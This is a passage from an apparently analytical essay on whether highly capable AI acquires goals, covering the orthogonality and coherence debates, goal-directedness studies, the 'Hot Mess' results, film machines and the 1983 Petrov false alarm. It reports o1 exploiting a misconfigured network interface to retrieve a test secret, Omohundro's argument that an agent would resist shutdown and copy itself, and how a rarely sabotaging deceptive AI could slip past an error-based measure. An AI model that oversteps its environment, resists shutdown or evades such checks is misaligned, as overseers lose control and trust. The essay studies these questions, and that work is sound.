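The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours, and the Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

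However, some of the relevant records the model learned from may have come from its human competitors. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's software. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before the pair released it, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

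In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further results at once, many with Lean proofs. The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had managed to understand this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero. Those places determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

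A proof that a program accepts can still mislead people if the code proves a different statement from the one they care about, or if the program has a bug. The Lean community blog describes checks against both. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

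The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of early December, the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and no journal had published a complete human-readable account. In a second Navier–Stokes paper, released the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that the flow can break down with no outside force. This claim needs more caution, because Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported in November that the proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

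Alpöge's account makes it hard to say exactly who surpassed whom. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he could not yet explain with confidence. So Claude surpassed the mathematician working with it on a problem no one else had solved, but with his expert guidance. The proof also doesn't show that people couldn't have solved the problem without AI. Hours later, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*, several people using AI have since found possible problems in Masullo's proof.

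A sceptic can still say that the machine only recombined existing mathematics, and Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* offers some support for this. It reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof used 12 of these fields, more than any of the other four proofs, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between fields. These numbers are rough, since Zador says that the sorting was automatic and that he is not a mathematician.

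But if this is recombination, then being restricted to recombination isn't much of a limit. Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so in that sense every proof recombines known material. The proof added no information about the physical world, so it doesn't refute the careful version of the sceptical argument. But that argument doesn't establish the limit it was meant to, at least in mathematics.

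### Where checks are slow or missing

The mathematical results also change how much the dispute over reinforcement learning matters. Suppose Yue and colleagues are right that this training mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. If a model finds a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts, then 10,000 independent copies making one attempt each would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. Lean could identify a correct proof among thousands of failures, so in practice the rare ability would be nearly as useful as a reliable one.

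Suppose a system writes 10,000 drafts of a bail law for New York, and one is better than anything a legislator would think of. Nobody has a program that can find that draft. Majority voting across the drafts would favour the most common ideas, and a panel of experts would choose the draft that seemed best to them. The system might therefore have surpassed human lawmakers in one draft without anyone recognising it.

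Training runs into the same difficulty. When people's ratings supply the reward, the system learns to produce what raters approve of, including any errors they share. Silver and Sutton argue that current chatbots therefore cannot discover better ideas that their raters fail to appreciate. They propose basing rewards on measured consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system. That would help where a good measurement is available quickly. But it may take ten years to show that a new cancer drug works, and a machine that proposes drugs faster doesn't shorten the time needed to observe whether patients survive. For some questions, such as whether a criminal sentence is just, people don't agree on what to measure.

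Mathematics has a gap of this kind too, since Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it explains anything. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have learned very little from it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A machine that surpasses people at proving theorems may still be worse than a good lecturer at explaining why they are true.

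*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the same models will keep struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. It is too early to tell, since skill at mathematics might carry over to tasks without a checker, just as AlphaFold's accuracy carries over to proteins that nobody has measured. Confirming that accuracy still requires measuring a few of those proteins. Testing the bail model in the same way would mean releasing some defendants whom judges wanted to jail and seeing whether they came back to court.

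## Whether great capability brings goals with it

The view that a general superintelligence needs no goals assumes that a system can keep becoming more skilled without becoming more goal-directed. Philosophers have mostly argued about this assumption from definitions, but researchers have recently begun to measure how far goals explain what real systems do.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine that planned better than any human might have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

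The thesis is plausible because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A route planner can find the quickest way to a hospital or to a casino by the same method. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this indifference was irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning his life around it.

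The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that can rewrite itself won't stay intelligent for long if its main goal is to be stupid.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it is compatible with a superintelligent oracle that has no goals. It doesn't estimate how likely bad goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of a hostile AI. This criticism is fair, because a kind of agent can be possible but very unlikely.

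*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes even the modest claim. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence never comes without values. That may be true of animals, but developers train a language model to predict text, and predicting badly doesn't deprive it of anything it needs to live. If the objection did apply to machines, it would also weaken the third view of superintelligence, because every intelligent machine would have values of some kind.

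### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine how writers use the thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

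Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if we read them charitably, but that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, at a much higher level, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine with far more of the same intelligence should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

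The first premise looks doubtful if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. A chess program works within a fixed "frame", the board and its rules, and getting better at chess doesn't make it more of a threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame this far would not also consider whether its own goal is a good one.

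Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligent Go player. In the standard story, this machine can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But it supposedly can't conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the others.

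Their point about frames is right for narrow systems, such as the chess engine that cannot protect its power cable. But their list of unreachable thoughts mixes facts with judgements. Any machine that understood human bodies well enough to plan a robbery would know that stabbing hurts people. Knowing this, or any further facts, may not determine whether it would avoid stabbing them.

### Häggström's reply

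The mathematician Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could not think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. In his view, a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but would rarely change it.

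His reason is that comparing two goals requires a standard. Suppose a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible evaluates switching to protecting ecosystems. It still has the paperclip goal while deciding, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keeping its current goal usually leads to more.

An AI can sometimes have reason to give up its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read a paperclip maximiser's code and threatens to destroy both it and every paperclip within reach unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it agrees, the more powerful machine will maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser agrees because doing so produces more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use such cases to distinguish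 two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment, and the blackmail case is a counterexample. The weak version requires only that each such combination can exist in some environment, which is consistent with the blackmail case.

Häggström also explains why the Go machine might never conclude that killing everyone has "negative utility". If the phrase means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe a false claim. If it means more suffering, the machine can easily see that the claim is true, but it has no reason to care.

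This reply assumes that no moral truth compels everyone who understands it to act on it. Häggström admits this and calls the opposite possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If all three are true, the paperclip maximiser would abandon its goal, but humanity might still not survive, because the true morality could favour replacing people with something happier. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

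Häggström's argument is stronger. A machine can use the same kind of intelligence, skill at finding means combined with broad knowledge of the world, both to escape human control and to serve a bizarre goal. But he assumes the machine already has a final goal. Müller and Cannon briefly mention that a superintelligent system might lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. Neither side establishes how likely such a system is.

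### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that capable systems will have goals. They divide intelligence into prediction (working out what one will observe) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). Excellent predictors will mostly agree because they are predicting the same world, but agents that are equally good at steering can pursue completely different outcomes, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

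They argue that goals arise from training. Training a system on difficult tasks strengthens whatever internal processes led to success. A memorised response may be enough for an easy task, but a hard one requires the system to detect that an approach has failed, find another and keep going until it gets the result. These behaviours help with programming, mathematics and running a business, so training on many hard tasks should favour a general ability to steer towards a result, even if nobody writes a goal into the program.

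When OpenAI tested its model o1 in 2024, the testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text, but because of a fault, the program wasn't running. The model scanned the network and found a badly configured interface that controlled the test machines. It used this interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret.

By the definition of a goal used here, o1 was pursuing one, since it found another way to the secret when the first was blocked. Training for hard tasks clearly can produce this sort of behaviour, which is unsurprising because persistence is a large part of what developers want from that training.

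But the testers had supplied the goal, which lasted only as long as the test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce lasting preferences as well, including unintended ones. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar. The comparison shows that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence that it will happen to AI, because evolution shaped animals that had to look after themselves for years, while a training task may be over in minutes. Training on much longer tasks would make the two cases more alike.

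### The coherence argument

A more mathematical argument that great capability brings goals starts with preferences that lose an agent money. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After three trades it has an apple again and is three cents poorer. Anyone who notices can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money.

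In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, and U is a number representing how much the agent values the outcome. One of the conditions rules out circular preferences like those in the fruit example. The coherence argument is that a superintelligent agent wouldn't leave people such easy ways to exploit it, so it would look to us like something that maximises a utility function. That sounds very much like a machine with a goal.

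The AI researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the last step doesn't follow. Take any system at all and consider complete histories of everything it observes and does. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is one the system would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximises this function by behaving as it does. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories full of the right twitches. The fruit trader is also a utility maximiser. If it values histories in which it pays three cents to end up with the apple it started with, nobody has exploited it.

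So "it maximises some utility function" is true of everything, and we can't predict anything from it. To get a useful prediction, we have to restrict the function, for example to how much money the agent has or how many people are alive, and the theorem doesn't supply that restriction. Shah still thought people might well build advanced AI systems with goals because such systems are useful, but this is a different argument.

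Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted Shah's construction in her reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), but argued that the pressure towards goals can still be real for an agent that already cares somewhat about the state of the world. Suppose the health ministry's agent spends $1 million on a vaccine programme that prevents 20 deaths, and turns down bed nets that would prevent 100 for the same price. If it cares about preventing deaths, it is failing by its own standard, because moving the money to bed nets would prevent another 80. It could also become coherent by deciding to value this exact pattern of spending for its own sake, but nothing it already cares about gives it a reason to do that.

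Grace's reply saves part of the argument. If a system has weak or conflicting goals and some way of correcting the conflicts, its corrections will tend to make it pursue those goals more consistently. A system with no preferences about outcomes has no such tendency. Grace also pointed out, in a later list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, that the strength of this tendency is hard to judge. People have always had conflicting preferences, and most manage without resolving them.

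### A mouse and some cheese

Shah's construction also makes goal-directedness harder to measure, because everything counts as having a goal if the measure accepts any utility function. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) address this by measuring how well a particular goal or chosen set of possible goals predicts a system's behaviour. Their measure, like List's test for agency, builds on Dennett's idea.

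Their simplest example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The measurer first proposes a goal, in this case getting the cheese. The next step is to predict what a mouse with that goal would do, making as few other assumptions as possible. This gives a family of predictions, one for each level of success, from a mouse that always misses the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always gets it. The measurer picks the member of the family that fits the real mouse best and compares its accuracy with blind guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

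$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_{\beta}(\text{action}) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where β sets how reliably the imagined mouse pursues the cheese (or avoids it, if β is negative), and MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

| What the mouse does | Log score of the best prediction | Log score of guessing | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
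| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that never touches the cheese is clearly not moving at random, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result can give such behaviour a negative score instead.

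They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A chess engine could therefore score high for winning the game but would score zero for keeping its power on.

When nobody knows what a system's goal might be, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an online content recommender that we might suspect of trying to change its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The result depends on which functions we allow. If we allow Shah's, the twitching robot gets the highest possible score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too pessimistic, because people who use the same list of candidate goals will get the same scores, though they may disagree about what belongs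 on the list.

The raw scores also rise with the number of decisions, because a longer task provides more evidence of a goal. A score of 5 on a long task may therefore indicate a weaker connection to the goal than a score of 0.69 on a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method only in small experiments.

### How fully language models use their abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea, Shah and colleagues examined how fully a model uses its abilities when given a goal. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has, and an ordinary test score doesn't distinguish between the two.

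The researchers gave models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. They first tested the separate skills each task required, such as estimating a height or carrying out a plan. They used the results to work out how well the model should do on the whole task if it used its skills fully, and compared this with its actual score. Suppose random choices would score 20, a model using its skills fully would score 80, and the model actually scores 65. It has gained 45 of the 60 points between the random score and the full-skill score, so its goal-directedness is 75%.

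Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. A model might, for example, stop measuring blocks before it had enough information, although it was able to take more measurements. Models that were more goal-directed on one task tended to be more goal-directed on others, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

These results show that a model can have an ability without using it. The goals were given in prompts, however, so the results don't show whether the models had any goals of their own. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since done much more training on long tasks, which should raise the scores if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training.

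### The "Hot Mess" results

If capable systems do end up with stable goals of their own, their mistakes should reflect those goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at whether models make the same mistake each time or different ones. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average:

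$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

They called the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A share near 0 means the model keeps failing in the same way, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, while a share near 1 means its failures are inconsistent.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights.

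The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain some of this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question or task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

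The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their remaining error was inconsistent, while on the hardest questions the share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their consistent error fell faster than their inconsistent error, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

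Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a bad goal. They point out that a language model is not inherently an optimiser, and that making it behave like one takes considerable effort. Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency, but averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

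### What the measure misses

The LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" in the technical sense has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. In the discussion that followed, the researchers agreed that their language had caused confusion and sometimes overstated the implications for superintelligence. They promised revisions, but defended the experiments and their view that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

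The technical sense can be far from the ordinary one, as a calculation for the software problems shows. The researchers recorded whether the model's code passed each of a set of tests. For a single test, the split works out as follows.

| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

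On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% automatically becomes more "incoherent". Over many tests, error-incoherence can rise or fall as the model improves, because it also depends on how the failures are spread across the tests.

Suppose an agent passes a test nine times out of ten, and whenever it fails, it sabotages the same file in the same way. Its error-incoherence is 90%, the same as if its failures were random slips. The researchers said in their discussion that a deceptive AI with a hidden goal would show up as bias. On a test like this one, that is true only if the AI misbehaves more than half the time. An AI that waited for a rare opportunity would score as highly incoherent.

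*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reason about them, doesn't settle the conclusion. The comparison of long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But an attempt may be long because the model got stuck, in which case the length is a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause.

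Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear correct answers, on which they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't match, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve, because a better model will follow the wrong objective more reliably. The results are therefore some evidence that models don't drift into stable goals of their own as they grow, but they are little help in predicting the behavior of a capable model that has learned to pursue a badly chosen reward.

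One commenter argued that solving a new problem requires breaking it into familiar parts and keeping track of a plan across many steps. A system that can't do this might outdo most people at most tasks and still fail at anything new. Since AI companies want systems that can solve new problems, they will train them to stay coherent across a plan, regardless of how the systems' mistakes change. This seems right, but a system can keep track of a plan without having a goal that lasts beyond it. For example, a system searching for a proof can stay consistent for thousands of steps and then stop.

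### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can look inside smaller agents, which makes it easier to see what training produces. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent learned from reward, and its developers had not given it a planning procedure or a simulator of the game.

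Even so, the researchers found plans inside the network. From its internal signals, they could tell which way the agent would push boxes many moves later. When they altered these signals, the agent carried out the altered plan. The plans appeared at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to think. This is direct evidence for part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since training on a hard task produced a form of steering that nobody had programmed.

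The goal an agent learns can differ from the one its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin for a reward in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully past obstacles to the end, often ignoring the coin. Its behaviour in the new levels was better predicted by a goal of reaching the end than by a goal of getting the coin.

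Both agents were tiny compared with a modern language model, and neither could affect anything outside its game. Nobody has yet read a long-term plan out of a frontier model as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

### A bail model, a predictor and a trained agent

For a narrow system like the bail model, none of these arguments gives much reason to expect goals. Better training makes its estimates more accurate, but it never has to overcome an obstacle, and it represents nothing beyond the facts in a defendant's file. Reinforcement learning can give a narrow system goals within its task, as it did with Sokoban, but more skill at pushing boxes won't extend them to anything else. The exceptions are narrow tasks that take place among people, where a system could become a problem without being general. A trading program that learns from its profits could learn to move prices as well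 as predict them, and a system that recommends videos could learn to change what people want to watch.

A general predictor is a harder case, because it has to model people who have goals and because, as the previous sections described, a short program can turn it into an agent. Prediction alone still gives it no preference between outcomes, so the coherence argument doesn't apply, but this depends on how developers score it. Suppose they publish its forecasts and train it on what happens next. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and training would then reward a forecast that helped make itself true. Scoring it only on events that its forecasts can't influence would remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. A very capable predictor without goals therefore looks possible, but its developers would have to be careful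 about how they score it.

We should expect a general agent trained on long, difficult tasks to show goal-directed behaviour, because training rewards it and customers want it. The evidence that such an agent will have one stable goal across all its tasks is much weaker. Everitt and colleagues found that models often did not use their full ability to pursue the goals they were given, and Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer. But both studies tested models less capable than today's best, and an agent can do serious damage pursuing a goal that lasts only a few hours.

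## Machines that judge humanity a threat, in stories and in models of agents

In many films, a powerful machine decides that people are a threat and sets out to kill them. Most researchers who expect conflict between people and AI instead describe an agent that harms people because they are in the way of its goal. A narrow system such as the bail model fits neither account, but it can still do great harm if people act on its output.

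### Four machines

Four well-known films give their machines very different purposes, and only two of the machines reach a verdict on humanity.

| Film | Purpose | Data | Verdict | Abilities the plot needs but hardly explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Run American nuclear defence | Military networks, with no details given | All humans are a threat | A wish to survive, a model of how governments react, long-term planning, control of missiles |
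| *WarGames* (1983) | Simulate nuclear wars and, later, launch missiles | Its own simulated wars | None, since it is trying to win a game | Persistence, deceiving its operators, breaking codes |
| *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) | Find one organisation's present and future enemies | Personal records of everyone | A separate verdict on each person | Near-perfect prediction of people's lives |
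| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Defend the world | Its maker's files and the internet | Humanity must die to save the Earth | Moral judgement, persuasion, engineering, an army of robot bodies |

In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computer Skynet "got smart", saw people on both sides of the Cold War as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. He doesn't say how it reached that decision. The 1991 sequel gives it a motive. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. To form this plan, Skynet has to know that people can turn it off, prefer to stay on, and predict what a foreign government will do, none of which a program would need if it only tracked missiles.

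The computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war without having any opinion of humanity. Engineers give it control of the missiles after many officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a drill. A teenager who thinks he has connected to a games company then starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War" as the Soviet side. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from a real war. It shows officers false Soviet attacks and, when they decline to retaliate, starts guessing the launch codes. It gives up only after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and finding that nuclear war, like that game, has no winner. It is much like the chess engine that cannot protect its power cable, except that the computer's possible moves include actions in the real world.

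In *The Winter Soldier*, the secret organisation Hydra plans to launch three flying warships that will shoot everyone an algorithm selects. The algorithm predicts who will oppose Hydra from records that, according to *What does Captain America* (Burt, 2023), include bank accounts, medical histories, voting patterns, emails, phone calls and school test scores. Hydra supplies the goal and the weapons, and the algorithm seems to have no wish to survive. It does nothing to stop the heroes when they replace the ships' control chips and make the ships fire on each other.

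Ultron is the only one of the four that makes a moral judgment and acts on it. The inventor Tony Stark wants a program that will protect the planet, and Ultron concludes that the planet needs protection from people. The plot requires Ultron to reinterpret its instructions, care about the result, recruit human allies and build a machine that can lift a city into the sky.

### A classifier that outputs "threat"

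If engineers retrained the bail model on intelligence files and renamed its output "threat", it would still take one person's record and return a number between 0 and 1. If it returned 0.99 for everyone alive, it would in a sense have judged humanity a threat, but only by scoring eight billion records separately. Its input would not represent humanity as a whole, and it could do nothing except return the next number.

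Someone has to add a rule, such as "if the score is above 0.9, fire", before that number can lead to a killing. The rule could be one line of code. It would make the combined system extremely dangerous without giving the classifier any new ability, since the classifier would return the same scores whatever the rule did with them.

Hydra would also have trouble training its algorithm. Courts have records of who came back for trial, but there is no such data on who will oppose Hydra in ten years. If Hydra used a list of the people it already considers enemies, the algorithm would learn Hydra's suspicions, including the mistaken ones.

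Even a very accurate version of the algorithm would mostly select the wrong people. Suppose one person in 10,000, or 800,000 people worldwide, will become an enemy of Hydra. If the algorithm finds 99% of them and wrongly selects 1% of everyone else, its list will contain 792,000 future enemies and about 80 million other people, so only about one in a hundred people on the list would ever have opposed Hydra.

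Governments already use classifiers to score people from their records, though a person often decides how to act on the score. Fischbach (2020) describes one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff screen calls about children who may be in danger. After sixteen months, the county reported that low-risk cases had fallen from nearly half of all investigations to one third. Audits found that the screeners treated black and white families more consistently. Later changes raised the algorithm's success at predicting bad outcomes from 78% to 90%. These results come from screeners and the algorithm working together, so they give little support for letting the algorithm order investigations alone.

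Burt compares Hydra's warships to autonomous weapons, and describes a Turkish drone that finds its target by facial recognition and attacks without an operator. The comparison is a good one, whatever the drone's exact abilities, because a weapon that matches faces can kill the wrong person without having a goal of its own.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. The system, called Oko, had one task and no goals. It used satellites to detect the heat of missile exhaust. That night, sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like exhaust, and RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

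Oko could not launch anything itself, so the danger came from what people were supposed to do with its warning. DePastino describes a strict chain in which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, would report to headquarters, which would report to the general staff, who would report to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would approve a retaliatory strike. Each stage had only minutes, because Soviet strategy was to launch before the American missiles landed.

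Petrov decided the warning was false. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed no missiles. He also thought the attack was much too small. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later told the Washington Post, in an account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute. He couldn't be sure until about 23 minutes had passed, when the missiles would have landed.

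Petrov's reasoning makes sense as a rough calculation, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, one attack in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, and Oko produced a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. The chance of a real attack that looked like this would then be one in a million, and a false alarm would be a thousand times more likely. The calculation shows why knowledge of how wars start was so useful. Oko lacked that knowledge, and improving its heat detector wouldn't have added it.

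It's hard to know how close this came to a war. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm, and someone higher up might have doubted it too. Russia Matters quotes Petrov as saying that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism. But the alarm came at a dangerous time, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, said the danger lay in Soviet leaders thinking that the Americans might attack and that the Soviet Union had better attack first.

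The United States had a similar scare in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a military exercise tape into a warning computer. The computer's output briefly led people to mistake a simulation for a war, as the computer in *WarGames* does. In Robert Gates's account, published by the National Security Archive, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski sat alone that night and didn't wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour.

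Soviet engineers later corrected the fault in Oko by checking its warnings against a satellite in a different orbit. Better accuracy helps, but it can also tempt governments to remove the officer who might question a warning. If a missile detector's warnings were right 999 times out of 1,000, leaders might see little reason to keep someone like Petrov, and the one false warning could then start a war.

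### Conflict without a verdict

An agent can be dangerous even if nobody trusts a wrong answer from it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is off, so Omohundro argues that, unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to copy itself to other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

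Unlike an ordinary chess engine, this robot needs a goal that extends outside the game, and it has to understand that people can switch it off. It doesn't have to dislike them, since it would have the same reason to act if a falling tree were about to cut its power.

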